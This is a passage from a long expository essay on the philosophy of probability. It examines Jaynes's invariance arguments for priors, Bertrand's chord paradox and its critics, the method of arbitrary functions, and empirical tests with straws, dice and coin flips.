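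Goyal, in *Prior Probabilities: An Information-Theoretic Approach*, instead derives α = 1/2 from an invariance principle based on information, then tests it on a different problem. A normal distribution gives a chance to every narrow interval of the line, so a prior over sets of chances implies a prior over the distribution's mean and standard deviation. According to Goyal, α = 1/2 leads to the priors that statisticians widely accept for those two quantities, while α = 0 leads to conflicting ones. He accepts that the idea of transformation groups is sound and concludes that some particular assumption in Jaynes's derivation must be wrong or implausible.

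It fairly tests whether one rule can serve for every problem, but it doesn't refute Jaynes on his own terms. Someone who knows that a distribution is normal knows a lot about how the chances of neighboring intervals are related. Multiplying each chance by its own constant would usually destroy the normal shape, so those transformations are no longer symmetries of the problem.

### Is a confused population ignorant?

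The weak point in the derivation seems to be the step from the population to a single person. Evidence that favors success raises every belief strictly between 0 and 1, so it also raises the average in any finite population where someone is uncertain. The distribution of beliefs can stay the same only if the population is infinite and has no average belief, or if everyone is already certain, some of success and the rest of failure. In the second case, nobody learns from the evidence because everyone is dogmatic, which is hardly what we mean by ignorance.

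Once the population had served its purpose, Jaynes let its members "coalesce again into a single mind", that of a statistician who wants to estimate θ. But she responds to evidence differently. For her, θ is the coin's chance, and a hint about the next toss doesn't move it. The hint changes how much weight she gives to each possible value. If the hint is three times as probable before heads as before tails, Bayes' theorem multiplies her density by 1 + 2θ. Haldane's prior, which we can write as 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ), becomes

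1/θ + 3/(1 − θ).

Her distribution now has three times as much weight near 1 as near 0. If we cut the prior off symmetrically very close to 0 and 1, her probability of heads rises from 1/2 to almost 3/4. The evidence therefore changes her belief considerably, even though it leaves the population's spread of beliefs unchanged.

So she needs some other reason to treat the transformation as a symmetry. *A Noninformative Prior on a Space of Distribution Functions* states the condition without referring to a population, as complete ignorance about every rescaled version of the chances. Under this condition, a coin with three times the odds of heads presents her with an equivalent problem. The condition may be reasonable for the rate of a rare mutation, which for all she knows could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. Etz and Wagenmakers describe Haldane's prior as suited to rare events.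 The condition is much less reasonable for a bent coin, because tripling even odds ten times gives 59,049 to 1, and she has good reason to doubt that any ordinary bend could produce such odds.

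## Does invariance settle Bertrand's chord problem?

A chord is a straight line that joins two points on a circle. In 1889, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand imagined drawing a chord at random in a circle with an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. In the usual version of his problem, we want the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, and chords closer to the centre are longer. A chord is therefore longer than a side exactly when its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. Bertrand applied the principle of insufficient reason in three ways and got three different answers.

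| What has a uniform density | When the chord is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| the chord's distance from the centre | the distance is less than half a radius | 1/2 |
| the position of one end on the circumference, with the other end fixed | the free end is on the opposite third of the circumference | 1/3 |
| the position of the midpoint within the circle's area | the midpoint is inside a circle of half the radius | 1/4 |

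To get 1/3, we turn the triangle so that one corner is at the chord's fixed end. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side when its free end is on the arc opposite the fixed end. The answers 1/2 and 1/4 conflict for the same reason as in the cube factory. Spreading the midpoint evenly over the circle's area, which gives 1/4, makes the square of its distance from the center uniform, whereas the answer 1/2 assumes that the distance is uniform.

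Bertrand concluded that the question was ill-posed. Jaynes collected the opinions of ten authors, including Bertrand, and most either agreed that it was ill-posed or said that the answers belong to different problems. Von Mises denied that such problems were part of probability theory. Only Borel preferred one answer. He chose 1/2 because most natural ways of drawing a chord lead to it, but he gave no proof.

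### Turning, shrinking and moving the circle

To make the problem concrete, Jaynes replaced the drawn chord with a long straw tossed onto a floor with a circle on it. The part of the straw inside the circle is the chord, and tosses that miss the circle don't count. The problem doesn't specify the observer's orientation or the circle's size or position, so a definite answer can't depend on any of these.

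Let f(r, θ) be the probability density per unit area for a chord's midpoint at distance r from the centre in direction θ. An observer who has turned through an angle α uses a density g, and the transformation equation is f(r, θ) = g(r, θ − α). The symmetry equation makes f and g the same function, so f can't depend on θ. The chord's length depends only on r, so this result doesn't constrain the distribution of lengths.

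For the size of the circle, we can draw a smaller circle with the same centre and a times the radius. A straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one, and both chords have the same midpoint. Let G(s) be the probability that the midpoint lies within a fraction s of the large radius. Among the straws that cross the small circle, the proportion with midpoints within a fraction s of the small radius is G(as)/G(a). If the two circles pose the same problem, this must equal G(s), so

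G(as) = G(a)G(s).

The solutions are G(s) = s^q for any positive number q. In terms of the density, this is the result that Jaynes obtained from a differential equation:

f(r) = q r^(q−2)/(2πR^q),

where R is the radius of the circle. A uniform distance corresponds to q = 1 and a uniform midpoint to q = 2.

The method of choosing a chord's endpoints on the circumference doesn't fit this formula for any q. It gives 1/3 on the circle where we apply it. But if we extend those chords into full lines, 48% of the chords they form in a circle half as large are longer than the side of that circle's triangle. So the method can hold for at most one size of circle.

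Invariance under changes of size still doesn't determine the probability that the chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. That probability is (1/2)^q, where q can be any positive number, so it can take any value strictly between 0 and 1. The same was true of the cubes when we could give any power of a cube's side a uniform density.

The position of the circle decides the matter. Keep the straw where it is and move the circle by a distance b. If θ is the angle between the direction of the move and the line from the old centre to the midpoint, the chord's distance from the centre changes from r to |r − b cos θ|. For straws lying at a given angle, the move shifts every distance by the same amount. The distance therefore behaves like the unknown position of a star, and only a flat density stays the same under every shift. This requires q = 1 and

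f(r) = 1/(2πRr),

so the answer is 1/2.

Uniformly distributed midpoints fail this test badly. Suppose straws fall across a large circle so that the midpoints of their chords are spread evenly over it, and we draw two small circles inside it, each with a quarter of its radius. In a small circle at the centre, 25% of the chords are longer than the side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. In one that touches the edge of the large circle, 49% are.

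Jaynes explained why the density f(r) is infinite at the centre. A chord with its midpoint in a small region away from the centre can point in only a narrow range of directions, but if the region includes the centre, the chord can point in any direction.

He also noted that invariance under moves determines the answer without considering size. The straws don't even have to point equally in all directions. If they all fell pointing north, half of the chords would still be longer than the triangle's side, as long as moving the circle didn't otherwise affect the fall. Invariance under changes of size still had to be checked, because if q = 1 had failed, no solution would have been invariant under everything the problem's statement left open.

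Jaynes's solution agrees with Poincaré's earlier distribution for random lines in a plane. Poincaré wrote each line as ux + vy = 1 and got the density (u² + v²)^(−3/2) for u and v. If we instead describe the line by its distance r from the origin and the direction θ of the perpendicular, then u = cos θ/r and v = sin θ/r, and the density becomes constant in r and θ. Its total over all lines in the plane is infinite, like that of the flat prior for a location, but its total over the lines that cross a given circle is finite, so we can rescale it to 1.

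### Broom straws on a five-inch circle

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested the prediction by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across. They sorted the chords from 128 successful tosses into ten groups by length. If x is a chord's length as a fraction of the diameter, the invariant solution gives x the density x/√(1 − x²), so long chords should be common. According to Jaynes, the results agreed with this formula, with an "embarrassingly low" value of chi-squared, which measures how far the observed counts are from the predicted ones. He didn't report the value or say how many chords were longer than the side of the triangle. He wrote that results would be more convincing if other people reported them.

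A test of this size could have distinguished the three answers. We would expect about 64 of the 128 chords to be longer than the side if the probability is 1/2, about 43 if it is 1/3, and 32 if it is 1/4. Chance would typically change these numbers by five or six.

The length of the straws also matters. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, points out that the prediction is strictly valid only for infinitely long straws. A finite straw has fewer positions in which it covers a long chord than a short chord. If ten-inch straws fall evenly over the floor and we count only those that completely cross the five-inch circle, the probability of a longer chord is 0.43. With 25-inch straws it is 0.48. If we instead count every ten-inch straw that touches the inside of the circle, extending those that don't reach across, the probability is 0.53.

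### Darts, spinners and falling sticks

Drory's main objection is that we can derive all three of Bertrand's answers from the symmetries Jaynes used. He excludes diameters, which all have the same midpoint, to avoid disputes about them. This doesn't change the three answers.

His argument starts from a difference in how the transformations affect a chord's midpoint. When one observer turns or uses another unit, the two observers still describe the same midpoint. When we move the circle under a straw, the chord gets a new midpoint, but if we select chords another way, the midpoint may stay where it is while the chord changes.

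For example, we could thread a straw on a dart so that it turns freely, and throw the dart at the circle. We then turn the straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. If we move the circle and leave the dart in place, we have to turn the straw to a new angle, because the same point is now the midpoint of a different chord. Invariance now means that the density at the dart's position must be the same whichever circle we use:

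f(r) = f(r′), where r′ = √(r² + b² − 2rb cos θ).

The density must therefore be constant over the circle's area. This requires q = 2 in the formula derived from scale invariance, so the answer is 1/4.

Drory gets 1/3 by using a spinner, a needle that turns freely on an upright axis. The experimenter stands at the centre of the circle, spins the needle and walks in the direction it points until she reaches the circumference. There she spins it again and draws a line through that point in the new direction, extending it both ways so that one half crosses the circle.

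Two angles describe the result, α for the walk and β for the line. Changing the size of the circle doesn't affect them. Moving the circle doesn't help either, since the experimenter has to find its centre before she can begin. But nothing connects the way she faces during one spin with the way she faces during the other, so we can measure α and β from axes that we turn independently. Their density must then satisfy

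f(α, β) = f(α − θ, β − φ)

for every θ and φ, which makes it constant. A line through a point on the circumference gives a longer chord if it lies within 30 degrees of the diameter on either side. This covers 60 of the 180 degrees of possible directions, so the probability is 1/3. (Each chord corresponds to four pairs of angles, but this is true of every chord and doesn't change the proportion.)

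Darts and spinners select points or angles from which someone must then construct the chord, whereas a straw lands as a chord. In case someone objects to this difference, Drory also considers a stick that we balance upright on the circumference and let fall. If it falls across the circle, it marks a chord directly, and it need not be longer than the diameter.

The transformations take another form here because the point of release has to stay on the circumference. Circles of different sizes must touch at that point to be compared, since the stick can't stand on two concentric circles at once. This comparison doesn't restrict the density. The circle can move only by turning about the point of release. Turning it shifts the angle at which the stick falls relative to the diameter, so invariance makes the density for that angle flat. The probability is again 1/3.

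Drory tried this with a circle on a sheet of paper. He dropped the sheet with a twist, twirled a pencil inside the circle to select a point on the circumference, and then released a thin pointed stick from as near upright as he could manage. The stick fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, or about 52%, which he took as a sign that he wasn't tilting it much to one side. Of those 363 chords, 123 were longer than the side of the triangle, or 33.9%. The expected number is 121 if the probability is 1/3, about 182 if it is 1/2 and about 91 if it is 1/4. Chance typically shifts the count by about nine, so the result fits 1/3 and clearly conflicts with the other two.

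| Procedure | What stays in place when the circle moves | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| tossing a long straw | the whole line | 1/2 |
| throwing a dart to mark the midpoint | the midpoint | 1/4 |
| walking from the centre and using a spinner | nothing, since the walk starts at the new centre | 1/3 |
| letting a stick fall from the circumference | the point of release | 1/3 |

Drory concludes from these cases that the procedure determines the symmetries. Jaynes's analysis was therefore about tossing straws from the beginning, so the straw experiment didn't confirm an abstract analysis of random chords. Gillies had imagined a scientist who starts with the answer 1/4, tests it with Jaynes's straws, finds it wrong and then arrives at the invariant solution. Drory replies that the same scientist might have used another procedure and found that 1/4 was right.

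He still considers transformation groups useful once we have chosen a procedure. Tossing a straw doesn't select a midpoint directly, so it isn't obvious which quantity should have a uniform density. We can work it out by asking what happens when we move the circle.

### One question or several?

The philosopher Louis Marinoff argued in 1994 that Bertrand's wording covers several questions, since different procedures for generating the chord give different answers. He distinguished procedures that generate the chord from the circumference, from outside the circle and from inside it, identified seven questions in all, and allowed that there might be infinitely many. Each question has a consistent answer, so in his view no paradox remains.

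One of his procedures shows that one question can change gradually into another. We choose a point outside the circle and draw a line through it, giving equal probabilities to equal ranges of angle and ignoring lines that miss the circle. If the point is almost on the circumference, the probability of a longer chord is close to 1/3. The probability is 0.48 when the point is one diameter from the centre, and it approaches 1/2 as the point moves further away.

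Shackel argues in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that this division doesn't rescue the principle. Bertrand asked about random choice in general, and that can be a single question even if there are several ways of answering it, just as someone who asks how to get to the river bank is asking one question even if there are several routes. If we don't know how the chord was chosen, we are ignorant of one more thing, and the principle was supposed to be a rule for what to believe when we are ignorant. Van Fraassen had made a similar point about being told which quantity is uniform.

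We could apply the principle to the methods themselves. If Bertrand's three methods are equally probable, a longer chord has probability 13/36, or about 0.36. But we lack a natural way to divide probability among methods, just as we lack one for chords, so Shackel argues that the paradox recurs for the methods, much as it did when we averaged over descriptions of a cube.

Marinoff can decline to give a probability until he knows more about how the chord is chosen, as a defender of the principle could do with the cubes. This avoids the contradiction but gives up some of what the principle was meant to provide.

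Shackel also doesn't accept that Jaynes found the one correct answer. Bertrand asked about a chord in any circle. He didn't require that a line selecting a chord in one circle also select a chord in every other circle it crosses. That connection between circles comes from Jaynes's straws, and treating them as infinite lines doesn't remove it. So in Shackel's view, Jaynes replaced Bertrand's problem with a narrower one and solved that.

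Shackel thinks we can eliminate the answer 1/4 because its method represents all the diameters by a single point, the centre, and so gives them probability zero, although together they cover the whole circle. But this can't be a reason to prefer the other two answers, because their methods also give the diameters probability zero. If the chord's distance from the centre is uniformly distributed, the probability that it is exactly zero is zero. If one end of the chord is fixed and the other is uniformly distributed around the circle, the probability that the two ends are exactly opposite is also zero.

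Shackel (2024) reports in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* that the philosopher Franz Brentano, in manuscripts from 1915 and 1917, argued for 1/4 because every point except the centre is the midpoint of exactly one chord. Brentano tried to correct the other answers using the distance each midpoint travels when the chords rotate about the centre. The midpoints of the shorter chords lie on average three-quarters of a radius from the centre and those of the longer chords a quarter, so the former travel three times as far. Multiplying the shorter chords' share by three changes the odds of a longer chord from 1 to 1 to 1 to 3, which lowers the probability from 1/2 to 1/4. But when the chord's ends are chosen uniformly on the circle, the same correction changes the odds from 1 to 2 to 1 to 6, which gives 1/7. Brentano got 1/4 in this case by multiplying by 3/2 instead, without explaining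 why.

Researchers are still looking for a single answer. Chechile has proposed one that differs from the classic solutions. He applies maximum entropy to what he regards as the primary quantity, then restricts how the random process may be transformed. This requires a reason for treating one quantity as primary, which the three original methods lacked.

### What "at random" has to mean

Nathan (1984), in *The Fallacy of Intrinsic Distributions*, denies that the invariances in a problem's statement can imply its distribution, and defends the traditional attitude to Bertrand's problem. Swanson's formal version of the principle also fails to single out an answer. If we know only that there is a circle, an inscribed triangle and a chord, it doesn't restrict the probability. Swanson takes "chosen at random" to add that the chord's location has some distribution. We describe this distribution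 by naming regions of the circle relative to a reference point on its edge. Turning the circle exchanges these names, so the distribution must be the same in every direction.

Swanson's rule imposes no other restriction. We can put any share p of the probability on midpoints within half a radius of the centre, as long as we spread the probability evenly in all directions, and p is then the probability of a longer chord. Every answer from 0 to 1, including Bertrand's three, is therefore consistent with the rule.

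Moving the circle has no effect in this treatment because the named regions move with it. But saying that the circle's position doesn't matter could mean two things. It could mean that the same method of choosing a chord gives the same probability wherever we draw the circle, which is true of all Bertrand's methods. Or it could mean that if we leave a line in place and move the circle under it, the line is just as good an example of a random chord for the new circle. Only the answer 1/2 meets this much stronger condition.

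Jaynes's best argument for the stronger condition is about someone who tosses straws without aim. He had proved that tosses that don't follow his distribution must give different distributions on different circles. Producing that result would take enough control to treat two nearby circles differently, which someone who can't be sure of hitting the circle at all surely lacks. Where her straws fall can't depend on where the circle lies, so half of her chords should be longer than the side of the inscribed triangle. Jaynes accepted that a precise machine could produce any distribution on a given circle.

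The argument requires only that the density of the straws hardly change over the width of the circle, so across the whole room they can fall more thickly near the thrower's feet. The argument also explains how tossing straws differs from Drory's other procedures. A blindfolded person could toss all the straws and look for the circle afterwards. But the dart thrower has to see the circle to centre the straw on the dart, the person with the spinner has to find the circle's centre, and the stick has to stand on the circle's edge.

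The phrase "the same symmetries" is somewhat generous to Drory, who applies transformations with the same names to procedures that depend on the circle in different ways. This doesn't weaken his conclusion, because Bertrand never said that whoever chooses the chord must ignore the circle. In Shackel's translation, Bertrand wrote "We trace at random a chord in a circle", which suggests someone who has the circle in front of her.

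Jaynes's version of the problem, which involves tossing straws, adds information about how the chord and the circle are related. He wrote that "presumably, we do no violence to the problem" with this change, since the chord is still just as random. If "at random" means without regard to the circle, the original question already included this information, and the answer is 1/2. If it means only that we don't know how someone chose the chord, adding the information is unjustified.

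Suppose a long straight crack runs across a pavement, and a child who hasn't noticed it draws a chalk circle that happens to cross it. The child could as easily have drawn the circle a few inches to one side. If we know nothing else about where the crack lies within the circle, moving the circle leaves our knowledge unchanged. Jaynes's argument then needs no experiment with straws to give a probability of 1/2 that the crack forms a chord longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle.

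Suppose a teacher draws a circle on a board and then a chord. The chord stops at the circumference, so she must have looked at the circle while drawing it. If we moved the circle and left the line where it was, the line would usually no longer be a chord, and if we extended it to make one, it wouldn't be a chord she chose. So we have no reason to accept Jaynes's assumption that moving the circle leaves the probabilities unchanged. Her chord may be more likely to pass near the centre, or she may have picked two points on the edge, and the probability depends on what we know about how teachers draw chords. Someone who hears only that a chord is "random" doesn't know whether it is more like the crack or the teacher's chord, and can't work out how probable each case is from the symmetries of the circle.

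## Do real dice, coins and cards behave as the symmetric prior says?

Jaynes used what the question left unspecified to predict how straws would fall on a circle, and the straws he tossed agreed with his prediction. An old objection is that this kind of success seems to derive facts about the world from ignorance. For example, someone who knows only that a die has six faces gives each face a probability of 1/6, and each face may then come up about a sixth of the time. Von Mises, whom Jaynes quotes, complained that neither Laplace nor his followers had ever explained "the sudden transition to the description of real statistical events".

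The usual reply is that the 1/6 describes what someone knows, which is compatible with many different series of throws, and isn't a forecast. The gambler with the loaded die, for example, gave a six a probability of 1/6 while knowing that this wouldn't be its long-run share. Jaynes wrote in 1973 that no argument from pure thought "can predict with certainty what must happen in a real experiment". He later gave the name "Mind Projection Fallacy" to mistaking one's own thoughts for real properties of nature (Jaynes 1990). An example is thinking that the spectator's 1/6 must be a property of the die.

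Jaynes also thought that Jacob Bernoulli had largely answered von Mises in advance with the law of large numbers. If every throw has probability 1/6 of being a six, independently of the others, the share of sixes in 20,000 throws will almost certainly lie within one percentage point of 1/6. But this result relies on the throws being independent, which symmetry between the faces doesn't guarantee.

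The reply protects the symmetric prior from the objection, but it doesn't explain why frequencies agree with the prior so often. That agreement is odd if the prior implies nothing about frequencies. Jaynes emphasized such successes. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, calculated the viscosity of a gas by treating certain cases as equally possible, and found that it shouldn't depend on the density. This seemed contrary to common sense, but experiments confirmed it.

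### What an unskilled dealer can't do

Jaynes explained this by arguing that any other result would take skill. If a dealer's shuffling doesn't make all poker hands equally frequent, he argued, then the probability of a given hand must depend on the order of the cards beforehand. To produce this effect consistently, the dealer would have to preserve some feature of the old order through the shuffle, which Jaynes thought required "microscopic" control over the details. He noted that people generally regard this skill as dishonest rather than impossible. He had argued similarly that a careless thrower can't make straws fall differently on neighboring circles.

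He admitted that he had no general proof. He had found no counterexample in about a dozen problems, and he hoped someone would define a space of all possible degrees of skill and show that nearly all of it leads to the symmetric result. But "nearly all" requires a way of weighting that space, and choosing the weights looks much like choosing a prior.

Shuffled cards can also depart from the symmetric prior without any skill on the dealer's part. In a riffle shuffle, the dealer cuts the deck into two packets and interleaves them. Each of the 52 positions gets its card from one packet or the other, so one riffle can turn a given starting order into at most 2⁵² others. Four riffles can produce at most 2²⁰⁸, or about 4 × 10⁶², of the deck's roughly 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders. That is fewer than one in 190,000, however clumsy the dealer is. Jaynes would say that she hadn't shuffled properly, which is true,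 but her only mistake was stopping too soon. Players should still treat all hands as equally likely unless they know the starting order.

### A wheel with narrow sectors

For one simple device, we can say exactly how little control a person must have over the outcome for the symmetric prior to hold. Poincaré (1912), in *Calcul des probabilités*, imagined a wheel divided into many equal sectors, alternately red and black. Someone spins it fast, and the color that stops opposite a fixed pointer depends on the total angle θ through which the wheel turns. We know very little about the probability density f(θ) of this angle.

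Draw the graph of f and cut the area under it into vertical strips, each as wide as one sector. The strips are alternately red and black, and the probability of red is the total area of the red ones. Call the width of a strip ε, and suppose that the slope of the curve never exceeds M, upward or downward. Across two neighboring strips, the height of the curve can then vary by at most 2Mε, so their areas differ by at most 2Mε². If the wheel never turns through more than an angle A, there are A/2ε such pairs, and

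|P(red) − P(black)| ≤ (A/2ε) × 2Mε² = MAε.

As the sectors get narrower, this limit shrinks to zero, whatever the shape of the curve.

Suppose the wheel makes at most ten turns, and the density rises steadily to a peak at five turns and then falls steadily to zero. If we measure angles in turns, M is 0.04. With 100 sectors, ε is 0.01 and MAε is 0.004, so the probability of red lies between 0.498 and 0.502. If a stronger croupier moves the peak to seven turns, the range widens only to between 0.497 and 0.503. But on a wheel with one red half and one black half, and the peak at five turns, the formula guarantees only that the probability of red lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

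This is the method of arbitrary functions, which the mathematician Eberhard Hopf extended to other mechanical systems in the 1930s. It explains why beliefs and frequencies can agree without anyone studying the croupier. We can read f as the proportion of spins in which he produces each angle, or as an onlooker's degrees of belief about the next spin. The two curves may look different, but if neither changes much across the width of a sector, both give a value of about 1/2 for red.

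The method requires some knowledge of the function. Poincaré remarked that we couldn't calculate anything if we knew nothing about it, and that here it is enough to know that its slope is bounded. For a real wheel, the bound must also be small enough for sectors of that width. A discussion on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's website includes the case of a density with one tall peak that lies mostly inside a red band. Such a peak has very steep sides, so MAε is large and red can be almost certain.

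A gambler can get a density like that by measuring. Live Science's *Physics Knowledge Can Tilt the Odds of Roulette* reports that Michael Small and Chi Kong Tse beat the usual odds with a simple physical model that used the ball's position and the relative speeds of the ball and wheel at release. Other players at the table, who haven't measured anything, have no reason to change their probabilities.

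The sectors must also be equally wide. If each red sector were twice as wide as each black one, then by the same reasoning red would come up about two-thirds of the time. An onlooker who had heard only that the wheel has two colors would still assign red a probability of 1/2, which would not match the observed frequency. The agreement between probability and frequency therefore depends on the wheel's physical symmetry, not on the onlooker's ignorance.

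### Wolf's white die

The Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf recorded 280,000 results of individual dice in the second half of the nineteenth century, according to a passage from Keynes's *Treatise* reprinted in the blog post *another runner in the night* (2009). In one experiment he threw a white die and a red die together 20,000 times. A fair die should show each face about 3,333 times, and chance would typically change that number by about 53. The white die did this:

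| Face | Throws | Observed share | Share predicted from two defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,246 | 0.162 | 0.164 |
| 2 | 3,449 | 0.172 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 2,897 | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 0.142 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 3,635 | 0.182 | 0.187 |
| 6 | 3,932 | 0.197 | 0.193 |

The number of sixes exceeds the expected number by 11 times the typical chance variation. Keynes noted that the six came up 38 percent more often than the four, and thought the results showed only that Wolf's dice were "very ill made".

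*Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell* (Rau, 2008) describes two defects that Jaynes suggested to explain the die's bias. The first came from hollowing out the spots, which removed more ivory from the 6 face than from the opposite 1 face, so the 6 side was lighter and tended to land on top. The second came from cutting the cube by machine, which can easily leave the last dimension slightly wrong. Because threes and fours were rare, Jaynes inferred that the die was slightly too long between the 3 and 4 faces, with its other two dimensions equal.

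He expressed the first defect as a condition on the average throw (3.598) and the second as a condition on the combined share of threes and fours (0.287). Maximising the entropy under these two conditions gives the last column of the table. *Inferring the Gibbs state of a small quantum system* (2010) gives a chi-squared of about 271 when the data are compared with a perfect die, and the two defects account for 262 of this. According to Rau, chance alone would produce a misfit as large as the remaining one about 2.5% of the time, so the die may have had another, tiny flaw.

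Jaynes chose the long dimension after looking at the results, and he didn't know the die's measurements. With three dimensions to choose from, one was likely to fit better than the others. The hollowed spots are a better explanation, because anyone could have predicted before the first throw that sixes would outnumber ones and fives would outnumber twos.

A prediction from symmetry can succeed even when the objects aren't symmetric, so not every statistic would have revealed the defects. In an earlier experiment with two dice, Wolf found that they showed different numbers in 0.83533 of the throws, very close to the 5/6 expected of fair dice. But if one die is fair, the two differ with probability exactly 5/6, however biased the other is. Even two dice with the white die's frequencies would differ in 0.831 of throws.

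Before Wolf started, someone who knew that one dimension of the die was too long, but not which one, should still have given each face a probability of 1/6, just as with a weight under an unknown face. But the hollowed spots are holes as well as labels, so we can't simply swap them as Clara and David did. Once she realises this, exchanging the 1 and the 6 changes something she knows about the weight of the die, which gives her a reason to favor the 6. She would need mechanics or throws to work out by how much.

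She could also have learned it from Wolf's record without any theory of the defects. The LessWrong post *Wolf's Dice* compares a fair die with one whose chances of landing on each of the six faces have a flat prior, and finds the recorded totals about 10⁵⁰ times as probable under the second assumption. Both assumptions give a probability of 1/6 for a six on the first throw. After 20,000 throws, the flat prior gives 3,933/20,006, or 0.197, for another six, while someone certain that the die was fair would still say 1/6.

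### 350,757 coin flips

A coin in the air resembles Poincaré's wheel, with heads and tails as the two colors. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard model, in which the flip obeys Newton's laws and small variations in how it begins are enough to make heads and tails equally frequent. In 2007, Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery added to this model the wobble that people give a coin when they flip it. The wobble changes the direction of the coin's axis of rotation, so the coin spends slightly more of its flight with the starting side up, as if that side had slightly wider sectors on the wheel. From measurements of real flips, the three researchers predicted that a coin would land on its starting side about 51% of the time.

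To test this, 48 people flipped 44 kinds of coin and caught them in the hand. In each series of about 100 flips, they chose the first starting side at random or by an algorithm, then began each later flip with the side that had just landed up. Of the 350,757 flips, 178,079 (50.8%) landed with the starting side up. That is about 2,700 more than half, while chance would typically produce a deviation of about 300. Heads came up 175,421 times (50.0%).

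Both figures can be right because the starting side varied. If a coin keeps its starting side with probability s, and each side is equally likely to start, the probability of heads is

1/2 × s + 1/2 × (1 − s) = 1/2,

whatever s is. The flips in a series weren't independent, though. Since each began where the last had ended, every result had a slightly better than even chance of being repeated.

The tendency differed between people. One flipper's coins landed on the starting side 60.1% of the time in 2,800 flips, while others showed no tendency. Without the four people whose rates were above 53%, the overall figure falls to 50.6%. The flippers knew what the study was testing, so some of them might have influenced the results, but Bartoš and colleagues think this unlikely because the flips were recorded on video and the results closely matched the prediction.

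The tendency faded with practice, which is the most awkward finding for Jaynes. The estimate for the first flips was 51.5%, and about 10,000 flips seemed enough to remove most of the effect. Fatigue or wandering attention might be responsible, but Bartoš and colleagues suggest that practised people wobble the coin less. They also cite an informal replication whose organiser noticed that the people with the most extreme results had visibly worse technique. If poor technique is the cause, the departure from symmetry occurs without anyone controlling the toss, whereas Jaynes had argued that departures require skill. The effect is small, though, and he was right that it would show up as a dependence on the initial state.

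Someone who sees heads facing up before the flip and knows about the study should assign heads a probability of about 0.51. If she bet a dollar on the side facing up in each of 1,000 flips, she would gain about $19 on average. Symmetry also doesn't require a probability of 1/2 for someone who sees heads facing up but has never heard of the wobble, because swapping the names of the sides would change what she knows from "heads is up" to "tails is up". She may still judge that the starting side makes no difference, but that is a slightly mistaken belief about the mechanics of coins.

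Bartoš and colleagues advise people who settle important decisions with a coin flip to hide the starting side. The coin still wobbles the same way, but if the person calling has no information about which side is up, swapping heads and tails leaves everything she knows unchanged, so her probability for heads is 1/2 even if she has read the study.

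## Is a rational person obliged to adopt an invariant prior?

Suppose Clara has to call a coin flip without seeing which side is up. Swapping heads and tails would leave everything she knows unchanged, but she is 60% confident of heads and offers no reason. Jaynes would say that she is inconsistent. Savage and other subjectivists would say that her opinion is unusual but consistent.

Subjectivists hold that a person's probabilities must be coherent, and they usually argue for this with bets. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $1 if it lands tails, and Clara's probability for each outcome is the price at which she would buy or sell its ticket. If she values both tickets at $0.60, someone can sell her the pair for $1.20, and she will get back only $1. If she values heads at $0.60 and tails at $0.40, nobody can guarantee her a loss this way. The argument therefore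 requires her two prices to add up to $1, but it doesn't require them to be equal.

Subjectivists expect people's opinions to converge as they see more of the same data. Suppose Clara's opinion about a bent coin is the one she would have after starting from Haldane's prior and seeing six heads and four tails, while David's corresponds to seeing five of each. Clara's probability that the next toss lands heads is 0.6, and David's is 0.5. After they both see 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, these probabilities become 706/1,010 and 705/1,010, which differ by about 0.001.

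Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, gives two reasons to tolerate such differences. Evidence can be complex, as it was two days after the 2020 American presidential election, when several states had not been called. His friends were following the same counts, but their confidence in a Biden victory varied, and there seemed to be no privileged way to weigh the evidence. Evidence can also be very sparse. Pettigrew's six-year-old godson knew only that Joe, Donald and Jo were running, so he had no evidence favoring any of them.

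Jaynes's best reply is that in science, other people have no reason to accept a conclusion that depends on who did the analysis. He therefore held that personal probability belongs to psychology. Savage's view must also allow for someone who is 99.9% sure, for no reason, that a die will land on four. A subjectivist can call her strange but not irrational, because her beliefs are coherent.

### Does exchanging the labels prove her wrong?

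Jaynes first stated his requirement for two people, who must assign the same prior if they have the same relevant prior information. He called this "the most elementary requirement of consistency". Savage denied exactly this, so using the two-person version against him assumes what it is supposed to prove. If Clara gives face 1 of a die a probability of 1/2 and David, using his own numbering, does not, they disagree, but neither is inconsistent.

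Jaynes then restated the requirement for two problems about which "we" have the same information, which makes it look like a demand on a single person. Suppose Clara describes the die in both numberings. She gives the face with one pip a probability of 1/2, whether she calls it face 1 or face 2, and each other face 1/10. Jaynes would object that she knows as much about "face 1" in one numbering as in the other, yet gives it 1/2 in the first and 1/10 in the second. But Clara can reply that she expects the face with one pip, and that changing its name doesn't change this expectation. Jaynes's objection succeeds only if information alone determines a person's probabilities, which Savage, again, denied.

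The argument does work against some people. If Clara always gave probability 1/2 to whichever face was called "1", then using both numberings at once would commit her to probabilities of both 1/2 and 1/10 for the same face. And if she herself judges that exchanging two faces makes no difference to how strongly she expects them, she must give them equal probabilities. A subjectivist can accept both points. Jaynes adds that her information, not her opinion, settles whether the exchange makes a difference.

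Even if information alone determines which priors are reasonable, Jaynes's proof works only if the information allows exactly one prior. Exchanging the faces must then leave that prior unchanged. But if the information allows a prior that favors face 1, by symmetry it must also allow the five similar priors that favor the other faces. The collection of reasonable priors is then invariant, although none of these six is.

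Swanson makes the obligation depend on what we want probability to measure. If it measures how strongly what we know supports some further statement, indifference is a natural consistency condition. But Swanson leaves indifference out of the definition of inductive logic, because modern probability theory doesn't require it. Pettigrew goes further and argues that anyone who wants to refute his permissive view must work out the one correct response to every body of evidence. That seems too much to ask, because someone could hold that the evidence fixes a single answer for an unexamined die but leaves several open for an election.

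### One person who knows both units

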